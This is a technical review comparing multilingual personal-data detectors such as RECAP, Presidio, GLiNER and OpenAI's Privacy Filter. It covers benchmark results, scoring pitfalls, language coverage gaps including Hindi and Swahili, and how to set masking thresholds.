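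| All 13 locales | 0.729 | 0.605 | 0.795 | 0.437 |

RECAP had higher recall than GPT-4o in every locale, usually with somewhat lower precision. Its overall F1 was 0.657, compared with 0.558 for GPT-4o. The gap is wider on F2, which gives recall more weight. Calculated from the overall precision and recall, F2 is 0.63 for RECAP and 0.48 for GPT-4o. Still, RECAP missed about four in ten items overall and more than half of the Vietnamese items.

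The Hindi texts contained 580 items of personal data. RECAP found 364 and missed 216, while GPT-4o alone found 310. RECAP also raised 25 more false alarms than GPT-4o alone.

Exact matching counts a span with one wrong end as both a miss and a false alarm, so not all of the 216 misses are leaks. But RECAP had only 102 false alarms in Hindi. Even if every one came from such a span, RECAP would still have left about 114 items, a fifth of the total, entirely unmarked.

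The paper gives no results by type of data, so an operator can't tell whether RECAP mostly missed names, addresses or identity numbers. An operator would need to know this to improve RECAP, because a better pattern could catch missed Aadhaar numbers but not missed names.

### Why Hindi gained most from the last phase

After phase 2, Hindi had the lowest precision of the 13 locales, at 0.426, with 356 correct detections and 479 false ones. Phase 3 cut the false detections to 102 and raised F1 from 0.503 to 0.696, the largest improvement of any locale in that phase. Nearly all of the gain came from removing false detections. F1 would still have reached 0.686 if the number of correct detections had stayed at 356.

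The false alarms were probably short numbers and fragments of longer items, since phase 3 is designed to remove those. Phase 2 had removed only 37 of them, because GPT-4o has no labels to choose between when a stray "14" matches just one pattern. The paper does not explain why Hindi had so many, but loose patterns are one possible reason. If so, stricter patterns could have prevented some of the errors without any calls to GPT-4o. Finnish and Arabic also improved considerably in phase 3, while Belgian Dutch had little to remove because its precision was already 0.909 after phase 1.

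Some of the figures for individual phases are hard to explain. Phase 3 only deletes spans, yet the number of correct detections rose from 356 to 364 in Hindi and from 1,049 to 1,118 in Swedish. GPT-4o may have given different answers in a new run, or the scoring program may fail to count some correct spans when spans overlap. The researchers also write that they scored span positions separately from labels. If so, choosing a label in phase 2 shouldn't have raised the number of correct Swedish detections from 584 to 1,049. The final scores are therefore more informative than the gains credited to each phase.

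### The comparison with ordinary NER models

Centific's researchers report that RECAP outperforms fine-tuned NER models by 82%, the relative difference between average F1 scores of 0.657 and 0.360. They acknowledge that the scores are not directly comparable. Most NER models have labels only for people, organisations, places and miscellaneous names, so they cannot label an Aadhaar number or a password.

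The choice of NER models also favoured RECAP. For Hindi, the researchers used a multilingual model trained on labelled data in ten other languages, and it had an F1 of 0.209. They used language-specific models only for Swedish and Vietnamese, and these did much better. The Swedish model scored 0.689 against RECAP's 0.703, though its recall was higher. The Vietnamese model scored 0.694 against RECAP's 0.571.

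The Vietnamese result suggests that a local NER model could replace GPT-4o for finding names. It doesn't prove that the NER model is better, because that model was tested on 242 items and RECAP on 2,250. Testing both on the same names would show whether to make the switch, but the paper doesn't do this.

The 17% advantage over GPT-4o that the researchers report is more meaningful because both systems had to find the same types of data. In Polish, however, the two were apparently not scored on the same data, since the counts for GPT-4o add up to 354 items and those for RECAP to 640.

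### How broad the test is

RECAP's developers say it supports more than 300 types of personal data. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (Meena, Skubisz and colleagues, 2025), a related Centific paper, counts 336 types in 13 locales but lists only 27 basic ones, such as name, age and passport number. Since 27 times 13 is 351, the paper seems to count most types once for each locale. An operator in India would therefore get about two dozen types.

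The developers also describe all 13 locales as "low-resource", meaning that little labelled training data is publicly available. Five are Nordic or Dutch, and two others are Polish and European Portuguese. The test covers only one Indian language, no African language and no Korean. The European locales did not raise the average much. Weighted by the number of texts, RECAP's recall was 0.63 in Europe and 0.58 elsewhere. GPT-4o alone had slightly higher recall outside Europe, at 0.46 compared with 0.42.

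A more serious concern is that the invented data may have been easy for the patterns to match. *Human + AI* (Rajgarhia, Mukherji and colleagues, 2025) describes how Centific produced chatbot prompts for the same 13 locales and six subject areas. Software generated the identity numbers from regular expressions and national format rules, and writers then put them into their texts. If the RECAP test used numbers from this generator, they would have had the tidy formats that patterns are written to match. The RECAP paper does not give the source of its numbers, and the two datasets may be separate, since their categories of text length differ slightly.

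Real chat messages are less tidy than the test data. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) warns that patterns fail more easily when people misspell words, write in fragments or format numbers in their own way. RECAP's recall for identity numbers could therefore be lower in Sunita's messages than in the test, and the overall figure is already low at 0.605.

### Hybrid detectors since RECAP

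GPT-4o is now an old model, and no one seems to have published a rerun of RECAP with a newer one. A newer model could detect names and addresses better and make better decisions in phases 2 and 3, but it could find identity numbers that the patterns missed only if the operator also asked it to look for them. Vats and colleagues have tested newer language models in 25 languages, but on different texts, so their results do not show how much RECAP would gain.

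*Using an LLM to Tackle Difficult Cases in NER for Nepali Tweets* (2026) applies a similar idea to names in Nepali, which uses the same script as Hindi. It combines a small Nepali NER model with Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google. In a final step, Gemma rechecks each of its own detections against the tweet and a definition of the entity type, and deletes those it rejects. RECAP uses GPT-4o for this kind of check only on ages and card security codes. Extending the check to names might remove ordinary words that RECAP mistakes for names, but it could also remove rare names. *An Agentic Workflow for Detecting Personally Identifiable Information in Crash Narratives* (2026) combines rules with a fine-tuned language model, but for road accident reports.

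Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, tested combinations that need less computing power on 100 synthetic American CVs. Patterns alone found 88.9% of the personal data. Adding an English NER model raised this to 100%, and the fastest version took a median of 13 milliseconds per CV. The perfect score is weak evidence about names in general, because the patterns had missed only the names of the applicants' references, and the generator used just five such names. All the CVs also had the same layout.

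RECAP first searches the text for the writer's full name and each part of it, since a company often knows from its records who is writing. This step would be useful in India. It would find "Sunita" and "Yadav" in a customer's messages without any model, but it would miss सुनीता unless the operator added the Devanagari spelling. It also cannot find the names of relatives whom the company doesn't know.

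The RECAP paper gives no figures for speed or cost. Each message needs at least one call to GPT-4o, and more for ambiguous and short numbers, so a live chat could slow down noticeably. RECAP also sends the entire unmasked message to the model's provider. An operator could avoid this by using a local model, as Mollaeefar and colleagues did in their study of shared chats, but would have to measure RECAP's recall again with that model.

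Another option is to use a large language model only while building the detector. Hsu and Berlin had GPT-5 Mini label 1.12 million texts and trained a small model on the labeled texts. One part of the small model predicts which types of personal data a text contains, and another marks the characters where the data appears. The program keeps a marked span only if the first part flags its type. This serves much the same purpose as RECAP's check on short numbers but needs no further calls to a large model. The median processing time was 20 milliseconds per text on a graphics processor. An operator would still need a second detector for names and street addresses.

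## REDACT: five detectors compared in twenty-five languages

In June 2026, Vats and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow published a comparison of detectors that, unlike Centific's, did not include one of their own. Their benchmark, REDACT, contains 13,427 synthetic texts in 25 languages, with 324,078 labelled items of personal data across 51 types.

### Building the texts

Four annotators first catalogued the forms that each type of data can take in each language. They worked separately, with help from Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, which they asked for rare forms as well as common ones. Their combined list has 4,127 patterns, including national identity numbers and dates of birth in seven calendars other than the Gregorian one. Only 51.9% of the patterns appear in the finished texts.

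A sampling program then chose nine settings for each text, including the language, subject area, length, format (one of seven, such as an email or a chat transcript) and amount of language mixing (none, light or heavy). The settings allow 10,886,400 combinations, too many to write, so the researchers used a covering array, a plan in which every pair of values from different settings occurs in at least one text. For example, the plan includes a Hindi chat transcript and a Hindi text with heavy mixing, but it doesn't guarantee a Hindi chat transcript with heavy mixing. After the researchers removed faulty texts and near-duplicates, 98.2% of the pairs remained. None of the nine settings controls the script, so the plan also doesn't guarantee any Hindi in Latin letters, which is how Sunita writes.

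A language model wrote each text in a single call under 16 rules and listed the personal data in it. A program found the position of each listed item, and GPT-4o-mini repaired texts that failed a check.

Two people then checked 510 items, ten of each type, and agreed with the type and the boundaries 99.1% of the time. In a separate check of 25 texts, fewer than 3.3% of the items lacked a label. These are good results, but ten items per type cannot cover 25 languages, so it is possible that nobody checked any Hindi addresses, for example.

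### The five scores

Vats and colleagues ran the detectors on 1,000 of the texts, 40 per language. They used the original multilingual GLiNER model, not the later version for personal data. The first two columns pool all types, while the third weights each type equally.

| Detector | F1, partial match | F1, exact match | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.145 | 0.063 |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.293 | 0.224 |
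| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.171 | 0.254 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.558 | 0.565 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.602 | 0.619 |

The two general language models perform best on every measure. A Claude model contributed to the catalogue and a GPT model repaired texts, which may have raised their scores, but that could hardly explain their 0.4 lead over Presidio.

The scoring rules probably explain more of it. Even under partial matching, a detection counts only if its type is correct, so an Aadhaar number masked as a phone number counts as a miss. The problem is worse for names, because REDACT labels "Sunita Yadav" three times, as a full name, a given name and a surname. A detector with a single label for names would mask all three but can match only one, unless the conversion between label systems gives it credit for the others. The scores therefore understate how much personal data Presidio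 and Privacy Filter would mask.

Presidio may also have lost points on identity numbers, because for types such as Aadhaar it discards any number with a wrong checksum. The prompt required the language model to write numbers with valid checksums, but none of the six quality checks that Vats and colleagues list tests this. Language models often get checksums wrong when they write a number in one go.

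The paper also doesn't report which language Presidio was set to, which determines the recognisers it runs. If the researchers left it on English, 0.195 is the result for an English configuration on mostly non-English text, and an operator who configures Presidio for each language should expect a better one.

Graehl (2026), in *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed*, did set up Presidio for each language. The test used 1,283 human-labelled passages in English, German, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Arabic and Chinese. It ignored entity types and counted a detection as correct if it and the labelled stretch each covered at least 80% of the other. Presidio had an F1 of 0.61 and the best of five versions of Privacy Filter had 0.37, the reverse of their order in REDACT. Most of the passages label only people, organisations and places, which suits Presidio's name models, so the result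 does not prove that REDACT's Presidio was badly configured. Set-up does matter, though, because the Chinese passages came with spaces between the words, and removing them raised Presidio's F1 over all seven languages from 0.57 to 0.61.

### Sensitive data and incomplete mentions

REDACT assigns each item to one of three sensitivity tiers. The high tier contains religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation, political party, trade union membership, crime, medical information, allergies and dates of birth. The middle tier contains names, phone numbers, addresses, account numbers and government identity numbers. The low tier contains cities, nationalities and job titles.

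Presidio's recall was 0.23 on the low tier and 0.07 on the high tier. It looks mainly for names, places, dates and numbers, so it has little chance of recognising an illness or a conviction. The other four detectors had their highest recall on the high tier, with 0.42 for GLiNER, 0.57 for Privacy Filter, 0.74 for GPT-4.1 and 0.77 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

An operator can't tell from any of this whether a detector would protect Sunita's first message. Her name, phone number, address and Aadhaar number all belong to the middle tier. The high-tier figures would matter if she told the chatbot about her diabetes, but they may still be too optimistic. Vats and colleagues warn that generated text tends to state such details in distinctive words, as in "Religion: Catholic". A person is more likely to reveal their religion by mentioning which festival the family is preparing for.

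Privacy Filter's 0.57 is also hard to interpret. Vats and colleagues attribute much of it to the model's broad labels for identifiers and accounts, but their rules put both in the middle tier. Either some items are in the wrong tier, or the conversion counts a broad label as correct for types it was not meant to cover. The model has no label for religion or illness, so an operator should not expect it to find them.

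The people who checked the 510 items disagreed about the tiers more than about anything else. They agreed on 90.5% of the items, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.25. Kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two published figures imply a chance agreement of about 87%, which fits two checkers who each accepted roughly 93% of the existing tier labels. On that assumption, both checkers rejected about 10 of the 510 labels, and one or the other, but not both, rejected another 48 or so. The kappa of 0.25 is therefore low because when one checker saw a mistake, the other usually didn't, not because the tiers are close to random. Errors on this scale could not explain the gap between 0.07 and 0.74, but they could easily explain the difference between GPT-4.1 and Claude.

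REDACT also distinguishes complete mentions from partial and obscured ones. Partial mentions include "J. Smith" and the last four digits of an American social security number. Presidio found 23% of the complete mentions and 2% of the partial ones, while GPT-4.1 found 78% of the partial mentions and Claude 84%. This is perhaps the study's most useful result for an operator in India, because names with initials, such as "K. R. Meena", and phrases such as "Aadhaar ending 2346" are also partial mentions.

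The figures for obscured mentions are less useful because the category combines placeholders with recoverable personal data. Presidio found 7% of these mentions, and the language models also had more trouble with them than with partial mentions. Some are text that somebody has already masked, such as "[NAME]", and missing those leaks nothing. Others are names and numbers garbled by scanning errors, which an operator would want a detector to find because a reader can often reconstruct them.

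### Scores by language and by type

Vats and colleagues chart the scores for each language. The two language models score highest and Presidio scores lowest in all 25 languages, including Hindi, Arabic, Thai, Korean, Japanese and Chinese. GLiNER and Privacy Filter score close to each other, and their order changes in a few languages.

Finer comparisons between languages are risky. Forty texts contain about 960 labelled items. If those were independent, a recall of 0.60 would have a margin of error of 3 percentage points. But errors tend to cluster, because a detector that fails on one part of a text often fails on the rest. With a modest correlation of 0.1 within each text, the margin would be 5 to 6 points. If the settings are evenly spread, only about two of the 40 Hindi texts would be chat transcripts with heavy language mixing.

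Presidio scored close to zero on most types of personal data, and all five detectors scored poorly on the parts of names. Labeling errors may explain some of the low scores on names. Names with several parts failed one of REDACT's six quality checks because the generator often split them incorrectly when they contained a patronymic (a name taken from the father's), a compound surname or an unusual order. A detector that split such a name correctly could therefore lose points. For government numbers and addresses, REDACT has an average of about 19 examples of each type per language, too few to tell, for example, how well a detector finds Hindi addresses.

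Other tests give clearer figures for some of these languages. *Meddies-PII* (Le, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested Privacy Filter and GLiNER2, the general successor to GLiNER, on OpenPII, a large synthetic collection. The table gives F1 scores with exact matching.

| Language | Privacy Filter | GLiNER2 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.745 | 0.687 |
| Indonesian | 0.664 | 0.688 |
| Malay | 0.640 | 0.692 |
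| Vietnamese | 0.634 | 0.628 |
| Chinese | 0.572 | 0.453 |
| Korean | 0.554 | 0.322 |
| Japanese | 0.549 | 0.366 |

GLiNER2 does as well in Indonesian and Malay as in English, but much worse in the three East Asian languages. Part of the drop probably comes from how it splits text into words. Graehl explains that GLiNER2 can mark only whole words, and that its default text splitter treats a run of Chinese characters as one word. When a Korean name has an ending attached, the detector has to mark the ending too, and exact matching then rejects the span. Much of this drop in score would not mean leaked data, since the mask still covers the name.

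For Hindi and Arabic, the closest data to chat is a set of synthetic conversations in eleven languages, including calls to insurers and therapy sessions. In *DialogPII*, Roller, Czehmann and colleagues (2026) trained a small detector on these conversations and tested it on others they had held back. The scoring ignored the type of personal data and counted any overlap as a match. Even with this lenient scoring and training data in each language, the detector's F1 was 0.88 in Hindi and 0.83 in Arabic, compared with 0.95 in English.

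Scores for addresses vary widely. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala measured Privacy Filter's F1 on addresses at between 0.30 and 0.85, depending on the dataset. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) reports that a multilingual GLiNER2 had an F1 of 0.85 for names, 0.97 for INNs (Russian taxpayer numbers) and 0.05 for addresses. The paper attributes the low address score to the need to join several pieces into one span. A detector that marks the street, house number and city separately can fail this test even if it masks all three.

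### How synthetic text can mislead

Vats and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that a detector's rank on REDACT predicts its rank on real text. One obvious difference is that REDACT's texts are much denser in personal data. They contain 24 items on average, whereas Mollaeefar and colleagues' pipeline flagged only 8% of shared chats as containing any. REDACT therefore provides little evidence about false alarms on the ordinary messages that make up most of a chatbot's traffic.

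Generated text in other languages can also follow English conventions. Graehl describes an early training set made by a program that translated English sentences and then filled in local names. In the Korean texts, only 3.7% of names had the family name first, as is usual in Korean, compared with 87.8% in the test texts. The detector trained on this data labelled 65 of 79 Korean surnames as given names. Writing Korean dates in the Korean format raised its F1 in Korean by 4 to 8 points. Roller and colleagues had people correct every translated conversation, but those reviewers still complained about addresses in English formats and the same few names recurring.

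REDACT is less exposed to this problem because its generator wrote each text directly in the target language, with patterns from that country. Nobody has measured how well that worked for Hindi or Thai.

An operator can reduce some of these uncertainties with little effort. The full collection has at least 453 texts in every language, more than ten times as many as the detector test used. Running a local detector on all the Hindi texts would reduce the margin of error to under 2 points. The operator could also ignore the types of personal data and count only the data that stays unmasked.

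### GLiNER2-PII and newer models

REDACT did not test GLiNER2-PII, the version adapted to personal data. Its developers, Zaratiana and colleagues, tested it on 100 legal and 100 medical texts from SPY, an English benchmark. Its recall was 0.72 on the legal texts and 0.68 on the medical ones, while three older GLiNER models scored between 0.31 and 0.43. Its precision was about 0.35 on both, so nearly two thirds of what it marked was wrong under exact matching. It sometimes mistook ordinary nouns and product names for people, so it may do poorly on Hindi names such as Asha that are also ordinary words.

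GLiNER2-PII had a higher F1 than Privacy Filter on both the legal texts (0.48 against 0.36) and the medical ones (0.47 against 0.39), but that lead may not be real. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala tested Privacy Filter on far more SPY texts, up to 2,000 in each field, and measured 0.45 on the legal texts and 0.46 on the medical ones. A different sample or a different conversion of labels apparently closed most of the gap between the two detectors.

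GLiNER2-PII was trained on data in seven European languages. On Graehl's human-labelled passages, which include Arabic and Chinese, it scored 0.69, ahead of Presidio's 0.61. GLiNER2-PII had an advantage here too, because Graehl did not count the types of personal data it has no label for.

Graehl's own detector scored 0.88 on the same passages. It is a token classifier built on XLM-RoBERTa and trained on texts in 35 languages that OpenAI models had labelled. Its training data also included other passages from the collections used in the test. Adding those passages raised its score by ten points under exact matching, so an operator should expect a lower score on text from a new source.

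The same study tested newer open-weight language models. On 659 passages in 35 languages, Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters had a character-level F1 of 0.84, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had 0.76. Graehl's detector had 0.92 and was roughly 200 to 1,000 times faster. The comparison favours Graehl's detector because OpenAI models labelled both its training data and the test data. Still, 5% to 8% of the language models' answers were in an invalid format, which would be a nuisance in a live system.

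GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are no longer the strongest models in their families, but no REDACT results for their successors seem to have been published. In *PrivacyBench V2.5*, a test by the data company Tonic.ai, GPT-6 Astra scored 90.1% and Claude Opus 5 scored 89.9%. These percentages are not comparable with REDACT's because the test also measures how consistently a system replaces personal data with invented values.

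### Languages without a usable test

Sixteen of REDACT's 25 languages are European, counting Canadian French and Brazilian Portuguese. French, Portuguese and Chinese each appear twice, so there are 22 distinct languages. Hindi is the only one from South Asia, and none is from sub-Saharan Africa. The table shows which of the four multilingual collections from 2026 include the languages most relevant to operators in Asia and East Africa.

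| Language | REDACT | Roller and colleagues | Le and colleagues | Graehl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Arabic | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Thai | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Korean, Japanese, Chinese | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Indonesian, Vietnamese | no | no | yes | yes |
| Tamil | no | no | yes | yes |
| Bengali, Urdu | no | no | no | yes |
| Swahili | no | no | no | no |

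A "yes" can be weak evidence that a detector works in a particular language. Le and colleagues built a clinical test with 300 texts in each of 17 languages, including Tamil, Thai, Burmese and Lao, and distorted two thirds of them with spelled-out digits, odd spacing and similar noise. Privacy Filter scored 0.54, GLiNER2 scored 0.48, and their own model, which had trained on data from the same generator as the test, scored 0.88. They report only combined scores for the 17 languages, so Privacy Filter could have failed completely in Tamil and still scored 0.54.

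Graehl's collection covers 35 languages, with an average of 34 passages per language. Its main scores are also pooled. OpenAI models supplied the labels, so for Bengali or Urdu the collection measures agreement with those models, not with a native speaker.

None of the four offers even that for Swahili, which tens of millions of people speak. An operator in Nairobi would have to collect and label its own messages before it could estimate recall.

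## OpenAI's Privacy Filter and the choice of threshold

An operator who labels messages in the local language can use them to measure a detector's recall and decide how readily it should mask text. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in April 2026, is a convenient example because anyone can download it and adjust how much it masks.

### One pass and eight categories

Privacy Filter began as a small language model that predicted the next token. De Bourcy and colleagues replaced the prediction step with one that labels tokens, and let the model use the words on both sides of each token. The model labels a whole message in one pass and uses only 50 million of its 1.5 billion parameters for each token.

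The eight categories are people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. For most of these, OpenAI trained the model to mark only private information, so it should mark a date of birth but not the date of a festival.

The model accepts up to 128,000 tokens, but in each of its eight layers a token draws directly on only the 128 tokens before it and the 128 after it. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala counted an average of 1.40 tokens per English word and 1.94 per Hindi word, so 128 tokens is about 91 English words but only 66 Hindi ones. Through successive layers, a token can draw indirectly on more distant text, though apparently not reliably. In one of OpenAI's tests, the writer announced that a code word such as "starlight" would stand for a national identification number and gave the number much later, and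 recall fell as the distance between the announcement and the number grew.

### Six settings that widen or narrow masking

For each token, the model gives a probability to each of its 33 labels. The decoder then compares whole sequences of labels. It adds up the logarithms of the probabilities, adds a bias for each step from one label to the next, and picks the valid sequence with the highest total:

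total = Σ ln p(label) + Σ bias(step)

An operator can set six biases. Software Mansion's *Interface*, a documentation page for app developers, gives zero as the default for all six. In the table, "background" means text that is not personal data.

| Setting | Step | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|
| backgroundStay | background to background | less masking |
| backgroundToStart | background to the start of a span | more masking |
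| insideToContinue | one token of a span to a further middle token | longer spans |
| insideToEnd | inside a span to its last token | shorter spans |
| endToBackground | end of a span to background | favours spans followed by ordinary text |
| endToStart | end of a span straight to the start of another | more spans side by side |

Suppose that Sunita writes "dawai Asha ko do" ("give the medicine to Asha"). The model gives "Asha" a probability of 0.2 of being a one-token name and 0.8 of being background. With all biases at zero, the decoder leaves the name unmasked. Marking it would take one step into a span and one step out, while leaving it takes two steps from background to background. The decoder therefore masks "Asha" when

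ln(0.2 / 0.8) + backgroundToStart + endToBackground − 2 × backgroundStay > 0

Since ln(0.2 / 0.8) is −1.39, raising backgroundToStart to 1.4 is enough.

Lowering backgroundStay also increases masking, but it favours long spans. A four-token address in the middle of a sentence replaces five background steps, so lowering backgroundStay by 1 improves the address's total by 5 relative to background. A one-token name improves by only 2 because it replaces two steps. Raising backgroundToStart by 1 improves both totals by 1, so its effect is easier to predict.

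Longer spans might help with Indian addresses, where a detector can mark "Kanpur" and miss the name of the temple next to it. But each setting applies to all eight categories, so raising insideToContinue could also extend the span "Sunita Yadav" to "Sunita Yadav hai".

The documentation is inconsistent about backgroundToStart. Its general rule is that positive values encourage a step, but the entry for this setting recommends negative values for higher recall. The general rule fits the other entries, so this entry is probably wrong. An operator should still try both signs on a few messages.

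OpenAI's *privacy-filter* repository includes a small file for these settings. An operator could keep one version of it for Hindi and another for English.

### National identifiers count as account numbers

Privacy Filter has no category for national identifiers. De Bourcy and colleagues define an account number as a credit card number, bank account number or other account identifier, and do not mention numbers issued by a state. Yet when they tested the model on PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic dataset, they counted twelve of the dataset's types as account numbers, including identity card, passport, social security and tax numbers. The model could therefore score well on account numbers overall while missing many national identifiers.

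The account number category is broad. In an example email from OpenAI's announcement, Privacy Filter masks a project file number, 4829-1037-5581, as an account number. An Aadhaar number can have the same form. If both become [ACCOUNT_NUMBER], the operator can't count the Aadhaar numbers in its logs or apply a stricter rule to them. In the same email, the model masks a product's launch date as a private date.

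OpenAI has apparently considered finer categories. *A Look at OpenAI's Privacy Filter*, a blog post by PII Eraser, which sells a competing detector, points to an unused list of 25 categories in OpenAI's published code, including "personal_gov_id".

An operator in India can run a separate Aadhaar recogniser alongside Privacy Filter and let the recogniser's label take precedence, or train Privacy Filter further. aria220's *privacy-filter-multilingual* is a further-trained version with 54 categories in 16 languages, including Hindi, Bengali and Telugu. On SPY, the English collection of legal and medical texts, fine-tuning on just 1% of the training data raised Privacy Filter's token-level F1 from 0.55 to 0.88, and 10% raised it to 0.96. Some of that gain came from learning SPY's conventions, such as labelling only the data of the person asking the question.

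Recall on numbers also depends on whether the text includes a clue to what they are. De Bourcy and colleagues wrote three sets of about 1,200 short English texts. One set contained only the personal data. In another, a clue such as "my home landline number" came before the data, and in the third, the clue came after it. The table gives recall for each set.

| Category | No clue | Clue before | Clue after |
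|---|---|---|---|
| Account number | 0.797 | 1.000 | 0.916 |
| Phone number | 0.318 | 0.919 | 0.574 |
| Address | 0.214 | 0.414 | 0.368 |
| Name | 0.885 | 0.994 | 0.955 |
| All eight categories | 0.584 | 0.863 | 0.705 |

These differences matter in chat because people often answer a question with just the number. Privacy Filter takes plain text and has no format for conversations, as PII Eraser notes. A gateway that checks each message separately would therefore give it "98765 43210" without the chatbot's question. The operator could put the question before the reply and check them together. In Hindi, clues also often come after the number, as in "2341 2341 2346 mera Aadhaar number hai".

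### OpenAI's results by language

OpenAI's headline result for Privacy Filter is an F1 of 97.43% on PII-Masking-300k. The dataset's test set has about 47,700 examples in Dutch, English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and none in an Asian or African language.

The figure also counts tokens, the more favourable of two scoring methods, and uses a corrected set of labels. With exact spans, F1 is 0.942 on the corrected labels and 0.926 on the original ones. The corrections came from GPT-5.4, which reviewed spans that Privacy Filter had marked but the dataset had not, and found about 10,000 missing labels. Human reviewers agreed with all 100 decisions they checked. De Bourcy and colleagues did not correct cases where the dataset had a label and Privacy Filter found nothing, because people agreed with GPT-5.4 on only 85% of those. The corrections raised precision from 0.940 to 0.968 and hardly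 changed recall.

Two further tests use synthetic texts in other languages. One resembles PII-Masking-300k and has about 950 examples for most languages. The other has about 1,190 short texts per language, each with a clue before the personal data.

| Language | General test: recall | General test: precision | Clue test: recall | Clue test: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | not tested | not tested | 0.956 | 0.962 |
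| Hindi | 0.889 | 0.882 | 0.790 | 0.887 |
| Bengali | 0.875 | 0.851 | 0.741 | 0.831 |
| Urdu | 0.877 | 0.880 | 0.759 | 0.829 |
| Western Punjabi | 0.853 | 0.847 | not tested | not tested |
| Indonesian | 0.897 | 0.877 | 0.718 | 0.801 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 0.921 | 0.913 | 0.786 | 0.926 |
| Japanese | 0.866 | 0.897 | 0.758 | 0.900 |
| Korean | 0.887 | 0.903 | 0.821 | 0.651 |
| Arabic | 0.856 | 0.902 | 0.719 | 0.860 |
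| Turkish | 0.883 | 0.852 | 0.715 | 0.824 |
| Russian | 0.890 | 0.900 | 0.793 | 0.914 |
| Portuguese | 0.931 | 0.935 | 0.760 | 0.890 |
| Hausa | 0.801 | 0.720 | not tested | not tested |

In the clue test, Privacy Filter missed 4.4% of the personal data in English and 21% in Hindi. Recall was lowest in Turkish and Indonesian, which use Latin letters, so the alphabet does not explain the gap. The model found a larger share of the personal data in Korean than in any other language except English, but over a third of what it marked in Korean was wrong.

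The absolute figures are less certain than the differences. English recall is 0.956 in the clue test but 0.863 in OpenAI's results by category, for what seem to be the same 1,181 texts. De Bourcy and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. The Hindi results may also overstate the filter's performance, because language models wrote the texts. Neither of OpenAI's tests includes Tamil, Telugu, Thai, Vietnamese or Swahili. A copy of the model's description on FriendliAI's *privacy filter* page lists its language as "Primarily English".

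### When to mask an uncertain span

Suppose that a detector gives the word "Asha" a probability p of being personal data. If the operator masks the word, there is a chance of 1 − p that the masking was unnecessary, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_over, where C_over is the cost of masking a harmless span. If the operator leaves it, the expected cost is p × C_leak, where C_leak is the cost of a leak. Masking is the better choice when

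(1 − p) × C_over ≤ p × C_leak

which gives

p ≥ C_over / (C_over + C_leak)

If both errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. If a leak is nine times as harmful as a wrong mask, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1, and the operator should mask "Asha" even though the word is probably not a name.

With Privacy Filter, an operator can reach roughly this threshold by raising backgroundToStart by ln 9, or about 2.2. This works for a one-token span when background is the only likely alternative. For longer spans, the increase corresponds less closely to the threshold, so the operator has to check its effect on labelled text.

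The harm from a masking error depends on the type of data and where it is masked. A leaked Aadhaar number can do more harm than a leaked city, and may bring legal penalties. A wrong mask in a live message can spoil the chatbot's answer, while in a stored log it only removes a detail that an analyst might have wanted. An operator can therefore reasonably use a lower threshold for logs than for live messages.

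The rule works only if p is a real probability. This requires a calibrated detector, meaning that about one in ten of the spans that score 0.1 are personal data, and likewise for every other score. Presidio gives 1.0 to every number that passes the Aadhaar checksum, and that score is not calibrated. In the invented log, only a third of those numbers were real, so p should have been 0.33. That is still above 0.1, so an operator who considers a leak nine times as bad as an unnecessary mask should mask them all.

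Most operators choose between a few settings instead of estimating the harm of an error on every span. The table compares two settings, using invented figures for a collection with 1,000 personal spans.

| | Narrow masking | Wide masking |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Precision | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Personal spans masked | 800 | 950 |
| Personal spans leaked | 200 | 50 |
| Other spans masked | 42 | 407 |
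| Total cost if a leak costs as much as one wrong mask | 242 | 457 |
| Total cost if a leak costs as much as nine | 1,842 | 857 |

At a precision of 0.95, narrow masking marks 800 / 0.95 = 842 spans, of which 42 are harmless. Wide masking prevents 150 more leaks but adds 365 wrong masks, so it is better if one leak does more harm than 365 / 150, or about 2.4, wrong masks.

Narrow masking would have the higher F1 (0.87 against 0.81), while wide masking would have the higher F2 (0.89 against 0.83). An operator who picks the setting with the best F1 has unknowingly decided how much weight to give leaks.

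Default settings do not produce a fixed balance between the two errors either. With Privacy Filter's defaults, Uppala measured a recall of 0.84 and a precision of 0.46 on English customer-support text, but a recall of 0.49 and a precision of 0.64 on English financial documents. Exact matching makes all four figures understate how well the filter masked personal data, but the balance clearly shifted with the kind of text.

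### Why one threshold protects languages unequally

Anyone who applies a threshold chosen on English text to other languages assumes that a score means the same in all of them. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on 25 models that choose between given answers and assign a probability to each. These models do not detect personal data, but companies apply thresholds to their scores in the same way, for instance to block harmful requests.

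For each model, the researchers set the lowest confidence threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were correct, and used it unchanged on matching questions in 13 other languages. Only 92.4% of the accepted answers were correct in Arabic, 91.3% in Hindi, 90.6% in Swahili and 90.0% in Tamil, where the share of wrong answers was twice that in English. This happened because the models were overconfident in the other languages. Their accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 percentage points, but their confidence fell by only 1.8.

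This kind of overconfidence makes a detector leak names when it assigns too high a probability to the label "ordinary text". The next table illustrates this for names in English and Hindi, again with invented figures.

| Detector's score | Really names, English | Really names, Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 to 0.05 | 3% | 11% |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 7% | 20% |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 15% | 33% |

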